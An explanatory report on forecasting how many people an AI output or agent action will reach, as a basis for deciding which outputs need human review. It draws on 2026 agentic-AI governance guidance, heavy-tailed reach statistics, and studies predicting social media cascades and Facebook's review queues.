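# Estimating how many people a single AI output will affect before it is released

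## What reach is and what a gate on it has to decide

The reach of an AI output is the number of people it affects. A chatbot, an image generator or a coding assistant produces far more than its developers and operators can read, and most of it goes out unchecked. If they could estimate reach before release, they could read the few outputs that would affect thousands of people and release the rest unread. Most experience with such forecasts comes from outside AI. Social media companies predict how many views a post will get, and governments sort regulations by expected economic effect and banks by size.

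AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, have made the problem more pressing, and several official bodies took it up in 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim that people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them. Their report, which accompanies the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, proposes that people decide only at certain points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

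The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand give much the same advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

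This advice does not include a way to count people. IMDA lists five factors that raise the impact of an agent's mistakes: the field it works in, its access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, the scope of its actions and their reversibility. The list, which IMDA describes as non-exhaustive, leaves out the number of people affected. The closest thing to it is the number of business processes the agent supports. Bengio and colleagues say more empirical research is needed on risks that spread to people who are not involved in an agent's operation.

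Operators can partly decide how much scrutiny an output needs without counting the people it will affect. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, put an AI agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. Each of these groups is an *impact tier*, a class that someone assigns in advance based on expected impact and that determines the level of scrutiny.

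Tiers are easy to apply because nobody has to forecast anything about the individual request, but they depend on requests of the same type staying alike. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, raise a similar objection to the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk tiers by intended use. The Act's drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, but that assumption is less reliable for an agent that plans its own steps and adapts as it goes.

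Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the AI company's model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, so a gate that stopped only those would stop about eight in every thousand, a manageable load for many operators. But Claude judged each call in isolation, and the researchers could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The figure also covers only reversibility, so it counts an irreversible email to one customer the same as an irreversible email to every customer.

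### Outputs, actions and the people they affect

An *output* is one thing an AI system produces, such as a reply, an image or a piece of code. An *action* is one step an AI agent takes in the world through a tool, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that older regulation assumes a human user stands between an AI system and its impact. That is true of a paragraph of advice, which has no effect until somebody reads it. But an action takes effect as it runs, so any review has to happen beforehand.

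*Reach* is the number of people an output affects, while exposure is the number who see it. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a painkiller and a user posts the answer online. Fifty thousand people see it, two thousand believe it, forty take the dose and three fall ill. Exposure is 50,000, and reach is somewhere between that and the three people harmed, depending on whether a false belief counts as an effect. Companies record views and shares far more readily than beliefs or illnesses, so most figures for "reach" measure exposure. Exposure can also be lower than reach, as when a line of code that a bank's customers never see locks them out of their accounts.

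A *gate* is a rule that holds an output or action for review when an estimate of its reach, its harm, or both combined passes a threshold. The glossary of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly do so. Anything a gate stops is at most a hazard. This makes gates hard to evaluate, because nobody finds out how many people a blocked output would have affected.

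### How one output gets to many people

Sometimes a user posts a chatbot's answer, a few followers share it, and their followers share it again. The chain of shares that starts from one post is called a *cascade*. The operator may know the size of the first audience, but how far the answer spreads after that depends on whether strangers choose to share it.

In other cases, someone publishes or installs the output for an audience whose size is already on record. For example, a newsletter might have 200,000 subscribers, or a program might run on 3 million computers that will all fetch the next update. The number of computers doesn't show how many people will be affected, though, because one machine may serve a single household or a whole hospital ward.

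An action can also change a system that many people depend on. If an agent deletes a database table, the deletion affects everyone who uses a service that reads from that table. Engineers use the term *blast radius* for everything an action could damage if it goes wrong. Before the action runs, an operator can look up the facts that determine its blast radius, but only if they have mapped which services depend on which. An operator can also shrink the blast radius without measuring it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this by isolating agents from one another and from the rest of a network.

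These routes combine. Suppose a coding assistant writes ten lines for one developer, who merges them into a library that a thousand other programs use. The lines have an audience of one person when the assistant writes them, and that audience grows only when the developer merges them, a decision the assistant's operator may never see. A gate at the point of merging would have much better information than a gate at the point of writing. An AI system may also give a similar output to a great many users. Each copy then reaches one person, so an estimate for any single copy will miss the total.

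### The decision rule

Holding an output for review has a cost, which consists of the reviewer's time and the delay to whoever was waiting. Review does some good only if the output is bad and the reviewer notices. Multiplying these parts together gives the rule. An operator should review an output when

(probability the output is bad) × (probability review catches it) × (harm per person) × (expected reach) > cost of review.

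Suppose, using invented figures, that one output in 1,000 is bad, reviewers catch half of the bad ones, a bad output does $10 of harm to each person it reaches, and a review costs $5. Review then prevents an average of half a cent of harm per person reached (0.001 × 0.5 × $10), so it pays for itself once expected reach passes 1,000 people. If the harm per person is $1,000, the threshold drops to 10 people. Above $10,000, one person is enough, and the operator should review every output of that kind. A gate based only on reach would miss these cases, such as advice that could kill its only reader.

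Harm per person and reach have to refer to the same people. An operator who measures reach in views needs the harm per viewer, and in the painkiller example that average includes the 49,997 viewers who did not fall ill. If bad outputs reach more people than good ones, as a sensational falsehood might, the average reach over all outputs will be too low, and the operator needs the expected reach of the output if it is bad.

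The factors in the 2026 guidance fit this product fairly well. Likelihood is the first term. Impact is harm per person multiplied by reach, though the guidance doesn't separate the two. Reversibility affects the harm. If someone can notice a mistake and undo it by the next morning, reviewing the output before release prevents only one night's damage.

The probability that review catches a bad output deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that reviewers fail to detect. It adds that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. IMDA suggests that operators watch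 for this by tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take to decide. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them.

If this is right, the probability that reviewers catch a bad item depends on the gate's threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more material to the same reviewers, who then catch a smaller share of the bad items and miss some they would have caught before. A lower threshold can therefore make the system less safe overall.

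### Why the rule uses the mean

Expected reach is the average of the possible audience sizes, each weighted by its probability. It can be far from the typical audience size.

| Number of outputs | People each one reaches | People reached in total | Share of all reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 | 0.9% |
| 90 | 100 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 90.2% |

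The median output reaches one person. The mean is about 111, and a single output accounts for 90% of the batch's total reach. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few cases account for most of the total.

Reviewing the 100 outputs in the last three rows covers 99% of all reach. Reviewing 100 at random covers 1% on average, but about nine in ten random samples contain none of the ten largest outputs and cover well under 0.1% of reach. The average comes almost entirely from the few samples that include at least one of those ten.

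With the earlier figures for harm and cost, reviewing the whole batch would cost $50,000 and prevent about $5,500 of harm. Reviewing only the ten largest outputs would cost $50 and prevent $5,450. The 90 outputs that reach 100 people each are not worth reviewing, since each review would cost $5 and prevent 50 cents of harm. If the tedium of reading 10,000 outputs halved the reviewers' catch rate, the full review would prevent only about $2,800, roughly half as much as carefully reviewing the ten largest.

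The rule uses the mean because the total harm from a batch equals the number of outputs multiplied by the mean harm, which is not true of the median. An operator who applied the rule using the typical reach, which is one person, would conclude that no output in the batch was worth reviewing.

The same reasoning applies to a single output whose reach is uncertain. Suppose an image has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a million people and will otherwise reach one. Its expected reach is about 2,000, which is over the threshold of 1,000, so the operator should hold it for review. In 499 cases out of 500, the reviewer will have spent $5 on an image that only one person would have seen. A gate that works correctly will therefore look wasteful nearly every time it holds an output, and an operator who judges it by a few cases will be tempted to switch it off.

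Heavy tails also make the mean hard to estimate from experience. An operator who measured the reach of a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs would miss the largest one nine times in ten. When that happened, the sample average would be around 11, a tenth of the true figure. Anthropic similarly cautions that most actions in its tool-call data are low-risk, but the averages can obscure the deployments at the extreme.

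### How to tell whether an estimate is any good

Researchers who predict reach often report *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. A model that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The calculation squares each error, so large errors dominate it, and when the distribution has a heavy tail, a single output can decide the score. A model that predicts the reach of 9,999 outputs in the batch exactly but predicts one person for the million-person output has an R² below 0.001. Another model that predicts the million-person output correctly and one person for everything else, including the nine outputs that reach 10,000, scores 0.999. A common remedy is to predict the logarithm of reach, so that the step from 10 people to 100 counts as much as the step from 100,000 to a million. This stops one case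 from deciding the score, but a model can then score well and still badly miss the one case that matters most to a gate.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual values on average, so it can hold even when single predictions are far off. A model that predicts 111 people for every output in the batch is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing which outputs to read. Calibration still matters because the decision rule compares a product with a cost, and predictions ten times too high would send far too much to review.

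The most direct measures of a gate are its *miss rate*, the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases it stops. Suppose for now that the dangerous cases are the ten outputs that reach at least 10,000 people. A gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% would stop nine of the ten, along with about 100 of the other 9,990, so roughly one review in twelve would concern a dangerous output. If the gate missed one of the nine outputs that reach 10,000 people, it would miss about 1% of the batch's reach, but if it missed the largest output, it would miss 90%. The miss rate is 10% either way, so an operator should also check what share of total reach the gate let through.

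All of these scores depend on when someone makes the prediction. An *ex ante prediction* uses only what is known before release, such as the content of a post, the size of its author's following or the list of services that read from a database. An *early-signal prediction* comes after release and uses the first minutes or hours of spread. Early-signal predictions use more information, so a paper's high accuracy may come from a few hours of data that a gate before release would not have. By the time of an early-signal prediction, however, some people have already received the output. The decision rule then uses the expected reach still to come, because review can prevent only that part of the harm.

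Whether the trade is acceptable depends on the route. It is hard to predict how far a post will spread over several days, but the operator has time to watch the first hour and step in. A deleted table or an update that installs everywhere at once leaves almost no time to intervene, so the operator has to estimate its reach from the dependency map or the list of installed machines before anything runs.

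## Predicting the spread of a social media post before it is posted

The reach of a social media post is hard to forecast because thousands of strangers decide separately whether to share it, but social media also provides the most data for trying. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) started from every tweet with a link in February 2015 and asked why such forecasts fall short. More work would help if researchers lack the right data or models, but not if chance determines much of the outcome.

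The researchers removed spam and kept only links to 100 popular English-language websites, including the *New York Times*, YouTube and Amazon. That left 852 million tweets by 51 million users. They counted retweets until the end of March so slow cascades had time to finish. Fewer than 3% of the cascades drew retweets from 10 or more users.

For each tweet, the researchers gathered information that was available before it was posted. Some of this described the content: the website, the subject category, the time, a spam score and a topic derived from the words in the linked page's title. More of it described the author: the account's age, how many followers it had, how many accounts it followed, how often it had tweeted and what it usually tweeted about. The researchers also calculated the average number of retweets for the author's last 200 tweets and for the last 200 tweets containing the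 same link. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the fourth.

A tweet's content alone predicted almost none of its spread, with an R² well below 0.05 even when the model included how the same link had done in earlier tweets. Basic facts about the author gave an R² close to 0.2, and adding the author's track record raised it to 0.42. On a smaller set of 183 million tweets with complete data, the best model reached 0.48. The author's track record alone predicted spread almost as well as all the features combined.

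A company that runs a chatbot can usually base its prediction only on the content, because it doesn't know which user will post the text, from which account, or how that account's earlier posts did. The platform where the user posts it has this information. As with the coding assistant whose ten lines end up in a shared library, a later check would be based on much better information.

The content features were crude, though. They could record that a tweet linked to a YouTube video about sport, but not whether the video was funny.

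### Accurate averages, unreliable single forecasts

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, had already tried to measure such qualities by asking people, but their main analysis was about accounts. They followed 74 million posts with shortened links by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in late 2009. They used each user's first month to predict the logarithm of the average size of that user's cascades in the second.

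The model was a regression tree, which sorts users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the group's average for each member. It could use ten facts about each user but used only two: the number of followers, and how often those followers had reposted the user's links in the first month. Its highest prediction was about 8.7 further reposts per link, for users with more than about 1,870 followers whose links had averaged at least 6.2 reposts from those followers.

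Predicted and actual averages agreed almost perfectly for the groups, with an R² of 0.98, but the R² for individual users was only 0.34. The 0.34 refers to each user's average over all their posts, although Martin and colleagues cite it as a result about predicting cascades. An average should be easier to predict than a single cascade, because averaging removes some of the luck. The two studies also used different data and targets, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.48 is a poor measure of progress.

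The gap between 0.98 and 0.34 comes from the rarity of large cascades. The median cascade consisted of the author alone, and the mean was 1.14 people including the author. Large cascades tended to start with users who had many followers and past successes, but most such users did not produce them. The model could therefore predict the average for these users accurately, but not which of them would start a large cascade.

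To test whether a link's content helped predict how far it spread, Bakshy and colleagues drew 1,000 links from across the range of cascade sizes, including the 100 largest. They paid people to rate how interesting each page was, how positive it made them feel and whether they would share it. Removing spam, broken links and foreign-language pages left 795 links. Pages that people found more interesting spread further on average, but none of the ratings improved the predictions of a model that already used information about the author. The model's R² for single posts was 0.31.

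The researchers attribute this to the common habit of explaining success by looking only at successes. People overlook the many interesting pages that did not spread, so an interesting page that did can seem to prove that interest drives sharing. The test was small, and its sample contained far more large cascades than an ordinary stream of posts, so the 0.31 may not hold for an ordinary stream. The test does suggest that crude features were not the only reason for the weak content result of 2016.

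### Skill, luck and the ceiling on R²

If a model explains less than half of the variation, the rest could be missing information or chance. Martin and colleagues wrote down a simple model to separate the two. *Skill* covers every stable attribute that bears on success, including the quality of the content, the author's following and the timing. *Luck* is whatever remains. With q for a post's skill, its success S is

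S = f(q) + ε,

where f(q) is the average success of posts with that skill and ε is luck, which averages zero. The share of variation due to luck is then

F = (average variance among posts of equal skill) / (variance among all posts).

A perfect forecaster would know each post's skill, q, and predict f(q). Its errors would equal ε, so the highest possible R² is 1 − F.

Suppose half of all posts would get 10 shares on average and the other half would get 30. That difference produces a variance of 100. If luck adds a variance of 300 within each half, the total is 400, and nobody can explain more than 0.25 of the variance in advance, whatever data they collect.

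Skill can't be observed directly on Twitter, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy there is unknown. The researchers had indirect evidence that they were near it. One coarse feature predicted almost as well as the whole collection, so they doubted that more features would help much. To study the ceiling directly, they built an artificial network where they controlled skill themselves.

1. They generated a network of 7 million accounts in which a few have enormous followings, as on Twitter.
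2. They gave each post a *reproduction number*, the average number of further accounts that catch the post from each account that shares it. This number stands for how contagious the post is.
3. They started the post at one account. In each round, the accounts that had just shared it had a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbor that had not. The cascade ended after the first round without a new share.
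4. They ran the same post from the same account 1,000 times. Only chance differed between runs, so the variance of the 1,000 cascade sizes measures luck.
5. They did this for 10,000 starting accounts and 800 reproduction numbers, which made 8 billion runs, and weighted the results to match Twitter's mix of large and small accounts.

They then calculated R² for a forecaster who knows the starting account and the exact reproduction number. R² was 0.93 when all posts were equally contagious, at a level that reproduced the average cascade size on Twitter. Posts then differed only in their starting account, and the account's follower count predicted their spread fairly well. An account with a million followers gets a fairly steady number of shares, much as a million coin tosses come out close to half heads.

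The researchers next let contagiousness vary between posts, with a standard deviation of 15% around an average reproduction number of 0.2. R² fell to 0.60, although the forecaster still knew each post's exact reproduction number. This is probably because some posts were now unusually contagious, and their cascades were both larger and more erratic. Those few cascades accounted for much of the total variance, and most of their variance was due to chance.

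A real forecaster can only estimate how contagious a post is. In a world where every post had a reproduction number of 0.3, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Both problems occur together in practice, so Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are close to the R² of 0.48 they had reached.

That conclusion is plausible, but the simulation can't establish the 15% figure. It is one point on a curve, and the researchers did not measure how much contagiousness varies among real tweets. Their network also lacks features of real ones, such as tight clusters of friends and limited attention. The simulation does show that a forecaster with perfect information can still have a mediocre R².

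### The same songs in eight separate worlds

The direct way to measure luck is to release the same thing several times to similar audiences who cannot see one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers and young adults, and offered each person 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

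A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

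In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. The ranked column increased this inequality. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The researchers compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds. Each world recorded only about 800 to 1,000 downloads for 48 songs, so chance alone would have produced some differences. To check for this, the researchers split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of a world, and the halves differed less than the worlds did.

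If a song's popularity among independent listeners measures its quality, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' download shares were the hardest to predict, which is a problem for a gate because it depends most on forecasts for the outputs that would spread most. Salganik and colleagues argue that learning more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability, because the songs and the kinds of listeners were the same in every world.

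No band in the experiment had a following and every song started with the same exposure, so the experiment left out the best predictor of spread on Twitter. This makes it closer to the situation of an AI company that has a text and knows nothing about who will post it.

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how much early popularity leads to further popularity. In a similar online market with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

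The same process makes predictions from early signals more accurate, because a post that is ahead after an hour tends to stay ahead. Martin and colleagues call such predictions "peeking" and excluded them from their study. They object that peeking explains a post's later success by its earlier success and doesn't help someone who is still creating the post. A platform can still use these predictions to decide which posts its moderators should read first, as Facebook does with predicted views.

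### What newer models have added

Models that interpret text and images have improved greatly since 2016, so they offer a better test of whether content predicts spread. Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, collected 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities in the spring of 2025 and tracked the reactions to each for at least a day. They trained models on the first eight weeks of data and tested them on the last two. Some models read the text or image directly. Others used labels from Google's Gemini for features such as each meme's tone, its template, the facial expressions in it and whether it was offensive.

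Only 4.73% of the memes counted as viral. The researchers scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged memes that go viral, and recall is the share of viral memes that the model flags. The score summarizes the trade-off between the two across every threshold for flagging a meme. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about 0.05 here, which is the share of viral memes.

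| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | about 0.05 |
| Content only | 0.13 |
| Everything known after 30 minutes | 0.43 |
| Everything known after 60 minutes | 0.54 |
| Everything known after 120 minutes | 0.65 |
| Everything known after 420 minutes | 0.80 |

No model that used only content scored above 0.13, whether it took the meme itself or Gemini's labels as input. A model that used no content scored 0.35 from the author's record, the size of the community, how long the meme stayed in Reddit's list of new posts, and whether it moved to a more prominent list. The last two are known only after posting, so the 0.35 is not a true advance prediction.

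Two choices in preparing the data limit how useful these scores are for designing a safety gate. Dogan and colleagues scaled engagement by community size, so a viral meme in a small community may reach fewer people than an unremarkable one in a large community. They also excluded memes that moderators had removed, which are among the posts a safety gate would most need to catch. The results don't show whether those memes spread in the same way.

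Content is more predictive in *OmniTrend* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system separately estimates the appeal of a post's content and its likely exposure, then combines the two, using only information available before posting. It learns from older posts and predicts newer ones. On a set of 486,000 images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the actual results, where 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 means the two are unrelated. The correlation fell to 0.52 without the exposure estimate, which uses the author's followers and recent engagement, the posting time and how similar earlier posts performed. It fell to 0.65 without the content estimate.

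Some of that 0.52 may come from information about the author, because the content half's input includes the author's biography. The full system's score fell to 0.53 on posts with little history, the kind an AI company would often be working with. It scored 0.61 on a set of about a million short videos.

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, compared forecasts made before and after release on Bluesky and in three Reddit communities. One of their targets, the number of different people who join the discussion under a post, is closer to reach than a count of shares is, though it leaves out people who only read. In the Reddit community r/Futurology, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale was 1.859 when the model had only the post and its context, and 0.439 after three hours of replies. In natural logarithms, those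 errors mean the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about four and about two, respectively. On Bluesky, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.248 after 20 minutes.

These comparisons are a little loose because the later forecasts leave out discussions that had already ended. Waiting also means that some of the spread happens before the forecast is made. In the discussions still active after three hours, about 16% of all the posts and comments that r/Futurology would produce had already appeared. On Bluesky, the figure after 20 minutes was 23%.

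Sahu and colleagues also tested large language models on the Bluesky posts. They tried prompting the models directly, giving them similar past examples, and fine-tuning them on the task. Each approach asked the model for a number rather than having it simulate an audience. All three did worse than a purpose-built model, including when the post and its context were the only information available.

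### Whether a low R² makes a gate useless

Despite these results, a gate based on predicted reach might still work for posts. R² measures how closely a model predicts the size of every cascade. A gate only has to include the few largest posts among those it sends to reviewers, which is easier.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 posts and can review 100. Of the 100 posts from prominent accounts, 10 will reach 100,000 people each and 90 will reach 1,000 each, but nobody can tell in advance which 10 will spread widely. The other 9,900 posts will reach 10 people each. The best possible forecast is each group's average, which is 10,900 for prominent accounts and 10 for the rest. Its R² is only 0.12 because it is far off for every prominent post. Yet an operator who reviews the 100 posts with the highest forecasts reviews the posts that account for 92% of total reach.

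Now suppose that five of the ten big successes come from ordinary accounts. The same 100 reviews would then cover only half of all reach, and R² would drop to 0.03. They would still cover about 50 times as much reach as reviewing 100 random posts would on average. The gate's usefulness depends on whether large cascades start in places that the operator can identify beforehand.

Bakshy and colleagues write that on Twitter, a large following and past success are probably necessary for a large cascade but far from sufficient. They therefore advise marketers to spread their money over many people rather than pay one person to start a trend. A gate that selected posts for review by these two traits would miss few large cascades but raise many false alarms, which is tolerable if each review takes little effort. The paper also concludes that most word-of-mouth spread happens through many small cascades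 started by ordinary users. If so, much of the total spread would fall below any threshold, even if the gate stopped every large cascade.

Counting reposts also leaves out the author's followers, who are the first people who might see a post and the easiest part of the audience to forecast, because their number is on record. In the 2009 data, the median user had 85 followers, the mean was 557 and the largest account had nearly 4 million. A gate that sorted posts by follower count would hold everything from that largest account, whether or not anyone reposted it. Follower count is a weaker guide on platforms whose algorithms decide how widely to show each post. Ye and colleagues built their exposure estimate to address this problem.

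The most useful figure for an operator would be the share of total reach that a fixed number of reviews covers. None of the six prediction studies discussed here reports it among its main results. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that predicting only the most popular cascades might need a different measure and reveal different limits.

As a rough estimate, an operator who reviewed only the 183 million tweets with complete information would have read 21% of the full set of 852 million and covered 72% of its retweets. This probably overstates how well a real pre-release review would work. Complete information existed mainly for accounts that already had many followers or many retweets, and the researchers do not say whether they counted those retweets before February 2015. No team could read 183 million tweets either, and nobody has published what share of retweets a selection small enough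 to read would cover.

*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with a fixed budget. Its model uses a Reddit post's title, text, timing and community, along with the topics that had recently surged on Wikipedia, but no information about the author. A post counted as viral if it was in the top 10% of its community and had a score of at least 100, which 9.7% of posts did.

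At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 19,044 of 118,331 test posts, or 16%. These included 6,079 of the 11,459 viral posts, so about one flagged post in three was viral. The model missed 47% of the viral posts and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. Reading the same number of posts at random would have found about 1,840 viral ones, less than a third as many. At a much stricter threshold, the model flagged only 434 posts, a manageable number for an operator with time for a few hundred reviews. Of those, 307 (71%) were viral, but the model missed 97% of all viral posts.

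A real gate might do worse, because Somvanshi and colleagues split their posts at random instead of by date. The model was trained on posts from the same weeks as the test posts, possibly about the same news, and the researchers do not claim that it can forecast later periods. But a gate might do better if it used the author's track record, the strongest predictor on Twitter, which the model lacked. The results also count every viral post equally, so they do not show how much of the total engagement went to the posts the model identified.

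Any team with such a dataset could settle this by sorting its test posts by predicted reach and adding up the actual reach of the top 1%. The test set would have to be large, since a single post can account for much of the total reach. The operator would also need to know how much the result changes from month to month.

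## How Facebook ranks posts for human review by predicted views

Facebook's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. *How We Review Content*, published in August 2020 by two of the company's directors, King and Gotimer, explained that software now set the order of review. If the software rates a post as nearly certain to break the rules, it may remove the post automatically. It sends less certain cases to reviewers, ranked by virality, severity of harm and likelihood of a violation. Reviewers would therefore become less likely to read reports of minor violations that few people were seeing or sharing. Reach thus partly determines which posts people review, although most of the posts being ranked are already public.

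Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists the same three factors on a page last updated in November 2024. Severity is how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. Likelihood of violating is the chance that it breaks Meta's policies. Virality is how quickly people are sharing it. The factors correspond roughly to harm per person, the probability that an output is bad, and reach, but Meta does not explain how it weighs them.

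Meta defines virality by how fast a post is spreading now, not by a forecast of its views. *Scheduling with Uncertain Holding Costs and its Application to Content Moderation* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers, two of whom work at Meta, reports that the company has deployed a rule that multiplies a post's probability of violating policy by its views in the latest period. The paper also describes a rule that uses a forecast of the post's remaining views, but its source for that rule is a paper about a simulator of Meta's review system. The best-documented version of Facebook's ranking therefore predicts reach only by assuming that a post spreading fast today will keep spreading. The source for the deployment dates from 2022 and Meta's page is two years old, so the company may rank posts differently now.

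### Which photos will double

Ordering a review queue by early spread works only if early spread helps predict later spread. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues tested this in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), using public photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. They tracked each photo's reshares for 28 days and kept only photos with at least five reshares.

Almost all cascades stay small, so a forecaster who always predicts a small one will nearly always be right. To avoid this, the researchers asked whether a photo with *k* reshares would go on to reach the median final count for all photos that got at least *k*. Half of them do by definition, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

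In practice, this meant asking whether the photo would double its reshares. Cascade sizes roughly followed a power law in which a fraction of about *k*/*m* of the cascades that reached size *k* went on to reach a larger size *m*, so about half of them doubled in size.

For 150,572 photos, the researchers gave a model information about the first five reshares and asked whether the photo would reach ten.

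| Information available to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |
| The original poster, and how many people saw the original photo | 63.7% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Timing only | 78.0% |
| Everything | 79.5% |

The speed of the first few reshares was almost as useful for prediction as all the information combined, while the photo itself was of very little use. Predictions also improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from pages (the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities) and just under 70% for photos from ordinary users.

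These results are of limited use for a gate, because a rise from five reshares to ten hardly matters to an operator. A photo with five reshares has to double about ten times to reach 5,000, and by the same power law only about one in a thousand does. Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict, from the first reshares alone, which of the cascades known to become large would grow largest. This was much harder for cascades of 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than for those of 100 to 200.

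The researchers then compared copies of the same photo uploaded by different accounts. They found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 cascades in total. Typically, one or a few copies got most of a group's reshares. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all copies get equal reshares and close to 1 when a single copy gets them all, was 0.79. Yet when the researchers drew ten copies at random from each group, their model picked the most successful one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The copy that spread fastest at first tended to get the most reshares.

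These copies started from different accounts at different times, unlike the eight worlds in the music experiment, so luck does not explain all of the inequality. The largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of the uploads as from the last fifth. No one could tell from the picture alone which copy would spread, but a platform that saw the first few reshares of each copy would have a reasonable chance of predicting it.

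### Forecasting views over any period

Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Prediction of Information Cascades over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, built a model at Facebook that forecasts a post's views over any period. To decide what to review next, a platform needs short forecasts of how many people will see a post before a reviewer gets to it. Knowing that the post will probably double is not enough to estimate this. The platform also needs long forecasts to measure what its removals achieved.

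The model uses 1,889 inputs. Facebook knows 856 of them when someone posts:

- 23 describe the content, such as its language and whether it includes a video.
- 349 describe the page that posted it, such as its number of followers.
- 484 count views of the page's earlier posts.

Another 1,023 features track the post's own views, shares, comments and reactions over various stretches of time, so they are uninformative until people start to see it. The other ten are mixed and include the post's age.

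To combine these inputs, the researchers assumed that each view can lead to further views, for instance when a viewer shares the post, and that this effect fades exponentially. Mathematicians call this a *Hawkes process*. It implies that the expected number of new views over the next *t* days is

V(t) = V(1) × (1 − e^(−αt)) / (1 − e^(−α)),

where V(1) is the number expected over the next day and α measures how quickly the views dry up. One machine learning model predicts V(1) from the inputs and another predicts α. To train the second model, the researchers needed a value of α for past posts. One of their estimates was simply 1 divided by the average time at which a post's views arrived.

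Suppose a post's views arrive two days after posting on average, so α is 0.5, and the first model predicts 50,000 new views over the next day. The formula then gives about 15,000 new views over the next six hours, 110,000 over four days and 127,000 in total. As new views come in, the platform updates the counts and runs both models again. Each forecast takes the same time no matter how many views the post already has, which matters because a single post can collect millions.

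Haimovich and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 posts from public pages that moderators had reviewed and found to break no rules. Its forecasts of eventual views had a median error of 57%. It was much better at ranking posts, which is what matters for a review queue. The rank correlation was 0.82, meaning it ordered about 91 of every 100 pairs of posts correctly. The model may be less accurate for harmful posts, which the test did not include.

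The researchers did not report how accurate the forecasts were at the moment of posting, but they did compare posts by age. The median error was 45% for posts less than 24 hours old and 57% for older ones, and the forecasts ranked posts equally well in both groups. This comparison is a poor test of whether waiting improves the forecasts, because many of the younger posts had probably already collected some views, and posts of different ages may be hard to forecast for different reasons.

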